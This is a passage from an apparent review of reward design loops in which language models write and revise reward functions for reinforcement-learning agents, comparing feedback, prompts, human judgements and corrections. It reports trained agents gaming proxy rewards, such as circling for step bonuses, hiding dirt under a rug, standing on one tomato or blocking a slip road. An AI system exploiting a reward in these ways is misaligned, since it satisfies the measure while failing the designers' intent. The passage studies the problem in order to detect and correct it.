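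Cheng and colleagues tested DERL on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (text-based science experiments) and two sets of mathematics problems. On ALFWorld task types absent from training, agents succeeded 65.0% of the time with the reward DERL found. They succeeded 56.3% of the time with RLVMR, which uses a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps, and 29.7% with a reward for success alone. A version of DERL that changes the reward during training reached 76.4%. On ScienceWorld, the same version reached 98.2% on familiar task types but only 31.3% on new ones.

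They also compared DERL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two proposers that do not learn. One was GPT-4o, which read the previous round's formulas and scores. The other was DERL's starting model, left untrained, which amounts to random search. The table gives the mean test accuracy of policies trained on each round's rewards and the accuracy of a final policy trained on the best reward.

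| Proposer | First round | Lowest round | Seventh round | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERL | 75.1% | 75.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading scores | 76.9% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| Random search | 76.1% | 54.6% | 74.8% | 76.5% |

A policy trained only on correct answers reached 75.8%. DERL improved over the seven rounds, with one small dip, while GPT-4o's proposals did not improve even though the model had information on which formulas had scored well. The differences are small, however. DERL and random search start from the same model, so the one-point gap between them in the first round is due to chance.

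### Was behaviour outside the task score examined?

| System | What the language model reads | What selects the reward to build on | Behaviour outside the task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Statistics for each reward term, task score, episode length | Task score in the latest round | A person's comments on gait, in one experiment |
| CARD | Similar statistics, individual rollouts, results of the preference test | Nothing; it revises the latest reward | Not examined |
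| RF-Agent | Eureka's statistics, often for several rewards | Task score, number of visits, the model's own rating | Not examined |
| R²E | Rewards from a pool of five, with performance figures | Task score | Not in the main results |
| MLREF | Results for each module in the latest and best rounds | Task score, with a return to the previous pool after failure | Not in the headline results |
| DERL | A fixed instruction | None; validation scores train the proposer | Not examined |

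Because the last column is nearly empty, these agents' higher scores could reflect better behaviour, more effective use of gaps in the score, or both. One such gap is that the kettle test requires no pouring. These results therefore cannot show whether revision removes unintended behaviour that does not lower the score.

Better search makes the omission more important. In the earlier calculation for the best of 80 rewards, quality and error each contribute about 1.7 to the winner's lead, whether the error comes from luck or from credit for an exploit. For the best of 512, each contributes about 2.2. The larger search finds a better reward, but that reward's score also overstates its quality by more.

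Checking for exploits would take few resources compared with the search. CARD already collects 100 rollouts per round, and researchers could record contact forces during these rollouts or show a sample of them to people who have not seen the reward.

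## Controlled tests of whether feedback improves the reward

When a language model revises a reward, it has information about the last agent, new instructions and another chance to get the code right. Any of these could raise the success rate. Wang and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these effects, using the key puzzle (DoorKey-8×8), eight other grid puzzles and four tasks in a robot simulator.

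### The probe run and its three rules

In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, writes a reward function in Python from a description of the environment. The function can store information between the steps of an episode, so it can give the bonus for picking up the key only once. An agent then trains on the reward in a probe run of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop stops revising. Otherwise, a program checks the success rate and the mean reward against three rules.

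| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success rate below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success rate below 10% |
| Learning plateau | After more than 1,000 episodes, success rate between 10% and 70% and rising by less than 5 points |

The plateau rule cannot apply to a 500-episode probe run. Haiku then receives its old code, the two figures, any warnings and a fixed list of common failures to avoid, and writes a new reward. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the last reward. If the loop makes all three revisions, no probe run tests the third, so full training uses it even if it is bad.

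Wang and colleagues labelled the main fault in 49 generated reward functions that had been revised. In 23, the fault was reward flooding, where rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for completing the task. Their example is the bonus of 0.02 per forward step that led the agent to walk in circles. Another 17 were based on a misunderstanding of the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. The other nine had rare or mixed faults.

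A second language model labelled the same 49 rewards. When it gave a reward one of the two common fault labels, that label matched the researchers' in 32 of 34 cases, but the model missed eight of the 23 cases of flooding. The researchers' labels are the only standard here, since nobody else labelled the rewards by hand.

The reward-hacking rule targets flooding. None of the three rules detects a misunderstanding of the environment, although this was the more common fault on the grid puzzles. The fixed list given to Haiku does cover this fault, because it includes the facts that action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it one step forward.

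### Large gains on two puzzles, losses on two others

The table shows average success rates over ten seeds. "First reward" means the reward that Haiku wrote before any revision.

| Puzzle | No shaping | First reward | Revised reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
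| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap, corrected | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

On DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, revised rewards did significantly better than first rewards (p = 0.03 and 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). On DoorKey-5×5, the small version of the key puzzle, agents need no help, and revision only repaired damage done by the first reward. On FourRooms and LavaGap, revised rewards did better than first rewards but worse than no shaping. Wang and colleagues suspect that on FourRooms the bonuses interfere with the agent's exploration of the open layout. On the three remaining puzzles, no method succeeded more than 8% of the time.

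For LavaGap, the paper's main table reports a success rate of 88.8% with revised rewards, but a later passage corrects how successes were counted and reports 54.4%. The correction lowers the success rate by 26 points for Haiku's first rewards and by 34 points for its revised rewards, but does not change the rate without shaping. This would happen if the original method counted bonus reward as success, although the paper does not explain the error.

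The KeyCorridor result is also uncertain, and its average success rate of 86.7% is probably too high. The median seed reached 100%, but one reached 19% and another 50%. When later experiments ran the loop on this puzzle again with the same model, agents succeeded 71% of the time over three seeds, 55% over five, and 47% over ten with a more detailed prompt.

### Warnings or better instructions

Wang and colleagues tested which part of the revision prompt helps by removing parts of it. In one condition, the prompt contained only Haiku's old code, the success rate, the mean reward, a note that the results were suboptimal and a request for a better reward. Another condition added the fixed list of failures, but no live warnings about the latest agent.

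| What Haiku has when it revises | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, the fixed list and live warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Revising the reward from numbers alone achieved little, and on KeyCorridor the average was lower than without revision. The fixed list had a 59-point advantage on KeyCorridor (p = 0.002). Its 19-point advantage on DoorKey-8×8 is not statistically significant.

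Live warnings added 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference is significant. The DoorKey-8×8 gain comes from a single seed, which reached 1% without warnings and 100% with them. The other nine seeds averaged 97.2% and 97.3%. Wang and colleagues take this seed as a hint that warnings can rescue a hard case. The 1% result could also be bad luck, because Haiku wrote its revisions separately in each condition.

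The paper's worked example shows how little the warnings may matter. It follows one search on DoorKey-8×8:

- The first reward gave 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The agent in the probe run succeeded 29% of the time.
- Haiku removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for getting further to the right than before. Success rose to 67%.
- It increased the milestone bonuses and added more bonuses for exploring, which brought success to 78%.
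- The final reward dropped the exploration bonuses and instead penalised the agent for going 60 steps without moving. After full training, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

Although this looks like diagnosis followed by repair, no warning can have appeared in any round, because the reward-hacking rule requires a success rate below 20% and the weak-shaping rule requires one below 10%. Haiku had its old code, two numbers and the fixed list, which begins with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

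If general advice is what helps, Haiku could have been given it before writing its first draft. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues used the same text for first drafts and revisions. It fully described the environment's data fields and action numbers and gave advice on reward design. They also compared each revised reward with the reward it was revised from. They repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5, a larger model from Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

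| Model | Puzzle | First reward | Revised reward | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
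| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences is significant after correction for multiple tests. This is only weak evidence against revision, because the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four seeds improved and six did not change. The test calculates how often random signs on the differences would give a result at least this extreme. With four non-zero differences there are only 16 sign patterns, so p cannot fall below 2/16 = 0.125 even before correction. Haiku's interval on KeyCorridor includes both a large benefit and a large loss. On DoorKey-8×8, DeepSeek's first rewards left almost nothing to improve.

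### False alarms

A high mean reward with a low success rate can mean either that the agent is exploiting the reward or that it is partway through learning the task. Suppose a reward function gives 0.3 for getting the key and 0.3 for opening the door. An agent that has learned to open the door but rarely reaches the goal gets about 0.6 with a success rate near zero. Under the rule, this counts as reward hacking, so the language model tries to fix a reward that was working.

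Wang and colleagues looked for such errors by removing one rule at a time. Without the reward-hacking rule, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor but hardly changed on DoorKey-8×8 (93% to 95%). They conclude that the rule produces false alarms on these puzzles and triggers revisions that make the reward worse. They still kept the rule in the main system because it catches severe cases of flooding.

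The experiment had only three seeds per condition, so chance could produce large differences in success. When the researchers removed the plateau rule, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%, even though this rule cannot apply to a 500-episode probe run. That 53-point drop therefore arose by chance. The rise from 71% to 100% could also be due to chance, as could the effects of removing the weak-shaping rule, which lowered success on DoorKey-8×8 to 64% but raised it on KeyCorridor to 100%.

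The evidence from locomotion is firmer, because the cause is visible in the code. HalfCheetah and Hopper are tasks in which a simulated robot has to run or hop forward. They have no success criterion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot moved, while the mean reward was around 2,000. This triggered the reward-hacking rule in every round, and Haiku responded by removing reward terms that had been helping.

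For these two tasks, the researchers replaced the rule with one that compares the two halves of the probe run. It gives a warning if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but the robots did not clearly improve:

| Condition | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 1,864 | 453 |
| First reward | 2,190 | 485 |
| Revised, with false alarms | 2,040 | 525 |
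| Revised, with the new rule | 2,215 | 472 |

Scores differed between seeds by hundreds of points on HalfCheetah and by more than 100 on Hopper, so these results don't establish which rewards are better. Longer training made a much bigger difference on Hopper, where an agent trained on the default reward for the original loop's full budget of 1,600 episodes reached 882.

A false alarm is most harmful when the reward is already good. Sun and colleagues suspect that revising such a reward further can introduce unwanted changes and lower performance. Both their loop and this one select the last reward by default.

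The rules can also miss unintended behaviour. In the earlier arithmetic, the agent that circles for 180 steps and then solves the key puzzle has a success rate of 100%, so it would trigger none of the three warnings.

### Longer probe runs and richer summaries

A longer probe run gives a slow learner more time to reach the goal, which should reduce false alarms. The jump from 40% to 100% when Wang and colleagues lengthened their probe runs from 500 to 800 episodes fits this explanation, though it is based on three seeds. However, longer probe runs mean more training for every revision, and waiting long enough for the plateau rule to apply would at least double the length of each run.

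Telling the language model more about each episode did not reliably help. The grid puzzles can provide text descriptions of events, such as the agent opening a door, which the reward function can use. When the researchers removed these descriptions from both the prompt and the data, success over five seeds fell from 96.6% to 94.4% on DoorKey-8×8 but rose from 55.2% to 86.8% on KeyCorridor.

Based on the generated code, Wang and colleagues suggest that event descriptions led Haiku to write over-specific rules, and that without them it relied on the agent's position and what the agent was carrying. The rise could also be chance, since Haiku wrote new rewards for each condition and the standard deviation with event descriptions was 41 points. Either way, the main result for KeyCorridor does not seem to depend on event descriptions.

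### Revising one reward or choosing among several

Revision takes up to 1,500 more episodes than a single attempt, all in probe runs. To control for this, Wang and colleagues trained agents on the first reward for 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000. The longer training made no difference to the success rate on DoorKey-8×8 (57.9%), but raised it from 31.2% to 54.8% on KeyCorridor. The agents with revised rewards still did better, even though their final training lasted only 3,000 episodes.

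A loop with three revisions also has more chances to produce a good reward. So the researchers had Haiku write three independent rewards, tested each in a 500-episode probe run and trained a new agent on the best. This took as many episodes as revision, but Haiku never learned how any of its rewards performed. These agents succeeded 92.3% of the time on DoorKey-8×8, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. With revision, the success rate was 5 points higher on DoorKey-8×8, 27 points higher on KeyCorridor and the same on UnlockPickup, but none of the differences is significant.

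The DoorKey-8×8 result is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. Haiku's first rewards on this puzzle mostly either worked or failed, with few results in between. If each attempt works with probability 0.583, at least one of three works with probability

1 − (1 − 0.583)³ ≈ 0.93.

The same calculation gives 67% for KeyCorridor, compared with the observed 60.1%. KeyCorridor had more intermediate results, so the calculation fits it less well. A short probe run also may not always pick the best reward.

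Another control combined selection with revision. Haiku wrote two rewards and revised the better one twice using only the numbers, and the program trained the final agent on the best of the four. This control used the detailed prompt and matched the maximum number of model calls and episodes for the loop with warnings. It reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 94.6% for the loop with warnings, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 46.5%. These differences aren't significant either. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the control has no warnings and keeps its best reward, while the loop with warnings keeps its last. No experiment combined warnings with keeping the best reward.

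Selecting or revising a reward can help only if the choice of reward affects the results. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five rewards and five training seeds. On DoorKey-8×8, the reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results. The estimate was 50% for KeyCorridor and 7% for Hopper, with very wide intervals for both. On a task like Hopper, even ideal revisions may improve results only slightly.

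### Equal budgets in robot simulation

Few other studies keep the number of attempts equal while varying the feedback. Ma and colleagues did so for two rounds in one of Eureka's ablations, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a larger test. It runs Eureka's method on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and varies how a fixed number of candidate rewards is split across rounds. The language model gets no feedback if it writes all 16 candidates in one round, but if it writes one candidate in each of 16 rounds, it gets feedback before every attempt except the first.

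With 16 candidates, dividing them into rounds made no visible difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it), a single round did worst and more rounds did better. With 80 candidates, the advantage of more rounds disappeared. One round of 80 and ten rounds of eight both scored about 0.01 above five rounds of 16, on a scale where 1 means success every time. Even on the three hardest tasks, they differed by only about 0.01. Feedback therefore reduced the number of candidates needed on some difficult tasks, but a large enough search did as well without it.

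The same study added 30 design choices, one at a time, to Eureka, CARD and RDA. In RDA, a model that reads images rates frames from each rollout. Only four choices clearly helped: giving the language model a summary of the feedback instead of all the details, giving it a history of the last four exchanges, ranking rewards by task success, and evaluating each agent at the checkpoint where it scored highest under its own reward.

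Statistics for each reward term did not clearly help, although they had been useful in Eureka's own ablation. General tips on reward design did not clearly help either, whereas Haiku improved a lot with its fixed list. One possible reason is that such tips may have contained nothing new for Claude Opus 5, which wrote the rewards in this study. Another is that Haiku's list corrected a particular mistake about action numbers, which general tips would not do. Nobody has tested either explanation.

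One variant in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested, before training, whether each candidate reward scored an expert's recorded runs higher than those of a random policy. The test rejected none of about 600 candidates. Strong models may rarely write a reward that fails such a basic test.

Baek, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried feedback in the design of game levels in *PCGRLLM*. Their agent edits the squares of a level to fit a short story, for example one in which the player must meet a bat before picking up a key. The language model examines the finished level and comments on it before the next revision of the reward. They report a substantial improvement over an earlier system that did not examine the trained agent's levels. However, the new system also searches through a tree or graph of earlier rewards, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

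### Whether revision brings the reward closer to the task

A revision loop can raise the task score without making the reward a better description of the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests this by measuring the distance between the best reward of each round and the benchmark's hand-written reward. This distance, called EPIC, ignores potential-based shaping. It is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated.

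On Meta-World, the generated rewards started fairly close to the benchmark's, at a distance of about 0.2 for three of the four methods tested. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations of method and task, and rose significantly in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's did not score better either, with correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on a set of locomotion tasks. Revision improved the trained agents, but apparently not by recovering the reward the benchmark's designers wrote.

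A benchmark's reward is itself a proxy, so this doesn't prove that the rewards drifted away from the true objective. On two tasks in which a humanoid must walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Two policies the researchers scripted by hand earned about as much by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. All the trained agents came from revision loops, and the study has no matching ratings for agents trained without feedback.

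*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) compares two sources of feedback in a racing game, and its results cover more than the task score. A language model revised the rewards using either a person's comments or, in the control condition, its own assessment. Without the person, it still produced some expert-level rewards, but the average agent was markedly worse, most likely because agents spent too much time in collisions or off the course. The performance of successive rewards also tended to diverge. Both conditions included feedback, so the comparison does not show whether having feedback is better than having none.

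### What caused the gains

The evidence is strongest for better instructions, since the fixed list added 59 points on KeyCorridor. The list is the same whatever the agent does, so this gain did not come from watching the agent. It is less certain how much the list would help in the first prompt. Haiku's first rewards scored about 21 points higher on both puzzles with the detailed prompt than with the short one, but that difference is only about one standard error.

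Extra attempts can explain most of the improvement on DoorKey-8×8, where choosing the best of three independent rewards gained 34 points and revision gained 39. On KeyCorridor, choosing the best of three gained 29 points and revision gained 55. The effect of extra attempts overlaps with the effect of instructions, because a better prompt makes each attempt more likely to work.

It is uncertain how much the feedback itself helps. With equal prompts, revision raised success by about 8 points on average over the six comparisons, and some of that may come from the additional attempts. With ten seeds per condition and a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 18 points, so a comparison would usually miss a real benefit of 10 points. The robot-arm results suggest that feedback is most useful when a task is hard and each attempt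 uses a lot of resources, but those tests measured only whether the arm succeeded.

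## Loops in which people judge the behaviour

In Eureka's experiment with written comments, a person could object to odd gaits that the task score did not measure. In other systems, people write comments, choose between videos, or judge pairs of rollouts.

### Comments in plain language

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes a reward function from a description of the task and an outline of the environment's code. After training, a user sees a video of the agent and its learning curve, but no code, and writes down what should change. GPT-4 then revises the reward function, and a new agent trains on it.

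The main test of these comments used one task, in which a robot arm had to stack cube A on cube B and let go. The researchers acted as the user and gave two rounds of comments. When GPT-4 was given a worked example from another task before writing its first reward, the comments raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Without the example the gain was smaller, so the comments did not fully make up for a poor first draft.

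The paper includes one full series of revisions. The first reward gave about 3 for each step the arm held cube A in place on top of cube B, and 5 for each step cube A stood there on its own. The agent stacked cube A but kept holding it. The user wrote that the robot should release the cube, and GPT-4 raised the two amounts to about 5 and 10. The next agent succeeded only some of the time, so the user asked for a denser reward.

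GPT-4 also added a bonus of 3 for letting go, but put it in a branch of the code that runs only while the arm is gripping the cube, so no agent can ever collect it. A user who sees only videos cannot notice such a mistake, whereas the person in Eureka's experiment found a missing penalty by reading the program.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to lie down. The instruction did not specify which way up, and the first agent chose the orientation the user didn't want. One comment about the position of its torso corrected this. The comment supplied a part of the true objective that nobody had written down, which a better search against the same instruction would not have found.

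### Choosing the best and worst videos

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) requires less input from the person. In each round, GPT-4 writes six reward functions, the program trains an agent on each, and the person picks the best and worst of six videos. GPT-4 then receives the two corresponding reward functions, the values of their terms during training, and a description of how the preferred function has changed from round to round. The prompt instructs it to build on the good function and not the bad one, and contains no task score.

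Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners at the end takes another four, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues first replaced the person with a program that picks by task score without error. On nine Isaac Gym tasks, ICPL did about as well as Eureka with the same number of rewards per round. It also beat three older methods that train a reward model from scratch on comparisons. On the running humanoid, the best of the three scored 6.2 after 15,000 comparisons, while ICPL scored 9.2 after 49. But most of that lead comes from GPT-4's prior knowledge rather than the comparisons, because the best reward it wrote without feedback scored 8.3.

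Five volunteers then judged the behaviour, one for each of five tasks. Each ran five searches, and the table shows each volunteer's best result.

| Task | No feedback | Volunteer | Simulated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 11.14 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 8.39 | 9.23 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 10.74 | 13.23 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 24.13 | 25.03 |

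Searches with volunteer feedback did better than searches without feedback on every task, but each difference is smaller than the standard deviation among the searches without feedback. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because they had to pick their winners by eye, while the winners of the searches without feedback were chosen by task score.

Human judgement should matter most when a task has no usable score, but these tasks all have one. Yu and colleagues therefore created a task without a score, in which a humanoid had to jump like a real person. The most common result was an agent that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. It left the ground, which would have counted as jumping under a simple measure. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose an agent that tried to jump with both legs but never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the agents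 bent both legs and lowered the upper body before taking off.

Twenty other volunteers compared the final agent with the best of 180 agents produced without feedback, and 17 preferred the final agent. If they had chosen at random, a result this favourable would occur about once in 800 tries. As with the vote on Eureka's humanoid, everyone saw the same two agents, so the result is weaker evidence about the method than about those two agents.

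In the first round, the volunteer chose the failed two-legged jump for what it might turn into. A loop that keeps the highest score would have discarded it. Yu and colleagues report that the one-legged jump, once chosen, improved little in later rounds.

*REvolve* (Hazra et al., 2024), which appeared earlier as a baseline with automatic feedback, was designed around human ratings. It keeps a population of reward programs for tasks such as driving a simulated car. People compare pairs of videos, and the method converts their choices into ratings like those used in chess. Highly rated rewards are more likely to survive, and a language model alters or combines them to produce the next generation. The resulting agents did better than those from the automatic methods in the comparison. Rating every reward gives more detailed feedback than picking only the best and worst, but people have to watch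 more videos.

### Safety instructions before training

A person can also state a concern before any agent is trained. *DrEureka* (2024), a successor to Eureka, trains a four-legged robot in simulation and then runs the same policy on the real machine. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write a reward that produces safe behaviour as well as speed. When they left out the safety instructions, the simulated robot ran faster, but its gait did not carry over to the real one.

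The worse reward scored higher in simulation. Unlike comments on videos, the instructions require no new human work each round, but they cover only the dangers someone anticipated.

### Keeping the written reward and learning a correction

In the systems so far, a language model turns a person's judgement into code. Preference-based reward repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues whose guarantee came up in the discussion of theory, leaves the person's code as it is and trains a neural network g to correct it. The agent trains on

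proxy + g.

The test environments come with proxies that are known to fail:

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Insulin treatment | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards the average speed of all vehicles | Blocks the slip road so that cars on the motorway can go fast |
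| Watering tomatoes | Makes all tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler square | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there |

In each round, the program samples k rollouts from the newly trained agent and k from the reference policy, then collects a judgement on each of the k² pairs. The reference policy may be a crude imitation of a few demonstrations. Each round requires 361 judgements for each of the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic.

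The program that stood in for a human judge knew the true return G of every rollout and preferred A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(G_B − G_A)).

Under this rule, a rollout that is better by 3 wins 95% of the time and one that is better by 0.1 wins 52% of the time, so the simulated judge errs mainly when two rollouts are nearly equal.

An example in the paper shows why the method favours lowering the reward of the worse rollout over raising that of the better one. The agent has n options, and the proxy ranks a bad one first and the best one second. The reference policy always takes a third, mediocre option. One judgement shows that the mediocre option beats the bad one. If the correction lowers the bad option's reward, the next agent picks the proxy's second choice, which is the best option. Raising the mediocre option's reward far enough would instead make the next agent copy the reference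 policy. The example is built to suit the method, since it works only because the proxy was right about everything except its first choice.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared reward repair with several alternatives. One trains on the faulty proxy but penalises the agent for straying from the reference policy. Another learns a whole reward from judgements, without using the proxy. A third, which Cao and colleagues published in 2025, also learns a correction to the proxy, but it takes its pairs only from the current agent and does not favour lowering the reward. After two updates, reward repair clearly outperformed all of them except in the traffic environment, where learning a whole reward did as well. No alternative overtook it after the first round.

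In the tomato world, Cao and colleagues' method fails because every rollout heads for the sprinkler. The judgements favour rollouts that pass more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raises the reward along that route, and the agent never visits the tomatoes in the other half of the grid. When all of an agent's rollouts are bad, comparing them only with each other identifies the least bad. The reference policy gives the judge different behaviour to compare them with, and this policy need not be good. Reward repair matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

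Learning the reward model from scratch produced a new exploit. After about 1,800 judgements, the model had learned to rate rollouts with more visits to tomatoes higher, and it rewarded the agent for every step on a tomato square. The agent therefore stood on one tomato for the rest of the episode. The method's scores also rose and fell from round to round, so a designer who can't see the true score would not know which round to stop at.

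Some of the conditions were easier than those a designer would face. The researchers chose the networks' training settings for all methods using rollouts that included those of an agent trained on the true reward. The simulated judge compared returns, whereas the guarantee requires judgements that compare how far each rollout's decisions fall short of the best available ones.

The number of judgements is another obstacle. At ten seconds each, the 6,241 judgements in a round would take a person more than 17 hours. But they involve only 158 different rollouts, so a person who could rank them would supply the same information in much less time.

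### Situations the designer never saw

All of these judges see only what the current agent does in the current environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017 for situations that are new to the agent. The method treats the written reward as evidence of the designer's intent and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work where they tested them. Write w̃ for the written reward and w for a candidate for the true one. Let V(w̃, w) be the true return, according to w, of an agent trained on w̃ in the design environment. Bayes' rule then gives

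P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(βV(w̃, w)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, before taking the written reward into account. β measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Z(w) sums the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. There are usually too many to compute this sum exactly, so the researchers approximated it.

Their main example is a robot that has to cross a map to reach a target. The designer had grass and dirt paths in mind and wrote a reward for those, but the robot then encounters lava. If the reward gives lava a value of zero, a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight across the lava.

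An agent that applies the formula, by contrast, remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, because the written reward gives it no evidence about lava. The design environment had no lava, so that reward would have produced the same behaviour there whether lava was deadly, harmless or valuable.

Uncertainty alone does not make the agent careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lava square is worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and that a short cut across two such squares saves 4 points of travel. The average value of lava is zero, so an agent that maximises its expected return takes the short cut. The method therefore has the agent plan for the worst plausible case, in which the short cut loses 20 points on lava and saves only 4, so the agent goes round.

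The robot would treat anything unfamiliar with the same caution. It would avoid a harmless puddle just as it avoids lava, and might not set out if the only way to the target led through puddles. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise a different limitation, that inverse reward design needs the written reward to work nearly perfectly where the designer tested it. In their four environments, the written reward fails from the start.

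He and Dragan's assisted reward design, from 2021, starts from the same kind of uncertainty but asks the designer to help reduce it. The program keeps a range of candidates for the true reward and looks for environments where the designer's response would best narrow them down. These are often edge cases for the current reward. The designer sees what the agent would do there and revises the reward, and the program treats the revision as further evidence. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's reward function faster than waiting for such cases to turn up.

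For the lava robot, the program would propose a map with lava while the robot was still in development. The designer could then say that lava is bad, and the robot would have no need to avoid puddles. This works only if the program can generate maps with lava. If neither the designer nor the program includes a hazard, a cautious agent is the better protection, provided it recognises the hazard as new.

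### A limit in place of another reward term

Once people recognise an exploit, they usually add a penalty for it, which must exceed the reward the exploit brings. In Osei's cleaning gridworld, covering a piece of dirt with a rug raises the sensor count by 1, so a penalty of 2 makes covering it a net loss, while a penalty of 0.5 would not. A hard limit avoids this calculation by forbidding the action, or ending the episode, once the agent has done it a set number of times, however much reward it would bring.

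Osei's proof is about a hard limit, which remains untested. The agent instead trained with a penalty of 2, which is one more reward term.

It is also unclear how much the added penalty contributed. The first agent trained for 500 episodes on the sensor count, covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. The agent that delivered two pieces trained with the penalty, but it also trained for 800 episodes, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the number of deliveries fell back towards the first agent's even though the penalty was still in place. This suggests that the penalty can remove the reason to cover dirt without teaching the agent to deliver it. No run used the demonstrations without the penalty.

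One of the reported figures must also be wrong. Osei says the sensor count rose by 2 for one agent and 3 for the other, but both ended with a count of 23 on the same layout, so the rises must have been equal.

### When the judge is wrong

People miss failures too. Yu and colleagues give the clearest record of such a mistake, because they tracked a task score that was hidden from the volunteers. In the first round on the humanoid, the six agents scored 0.6, 2.7, 4.5, 0.2, 2.5 and 5.9. The volunteer rightly discarded the two that were mostly spinning and saw that two more were slow. The remaining two ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer picked the slower one. The same volunteer chose the second-best agent again in the fourth round.

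The search still made progress despite both errors. The volunteer's choices scored 4.5, 6.1, 6.8, 6.4 and 7.0 over the five rounds. Mixing up the best two of six does little harm, because the next round still starts from a decent reward. Picking a spinning robot would have done more harm, but the volunteer never did so.

Errors in judgement do seem to make feedback less useful. On the Shadow Hand, where a person has to judge how closely an object matches a target orientation, the volunteer's feedback improved results over no feedback by about a third as much as the simulated judge's did. The fraction was about two thirds on the Ant and about a tenth on the humanoid. These fractions are rough because each task had only one volunteer and the searches were so variable. Yu and colleagues dropped one task, in which a robot dog follows changing speed commands, because people could not tell from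 a video whether it was following them.

More raters would help with some of these errors. If each rater picks the faster of two robots 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But raters' mistakes are not independent when the video is misleading or leaves something out. A hundred people watching a film of the care robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm might all have approved of its behaviour. Experiments that use a simulated judge which errs mostly on close calls, as the reward-repair experiments do, do not test for this kind of error.

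The studies used few raters. In Text2Reward, the researchers judged their own system. ICPL had one volunteer for each scored task, and a single search took two to three days, mostly spent waiting for agents to train. The larger groups, of 20 people each, voted only on finished agents, so their votes could not change the reward.

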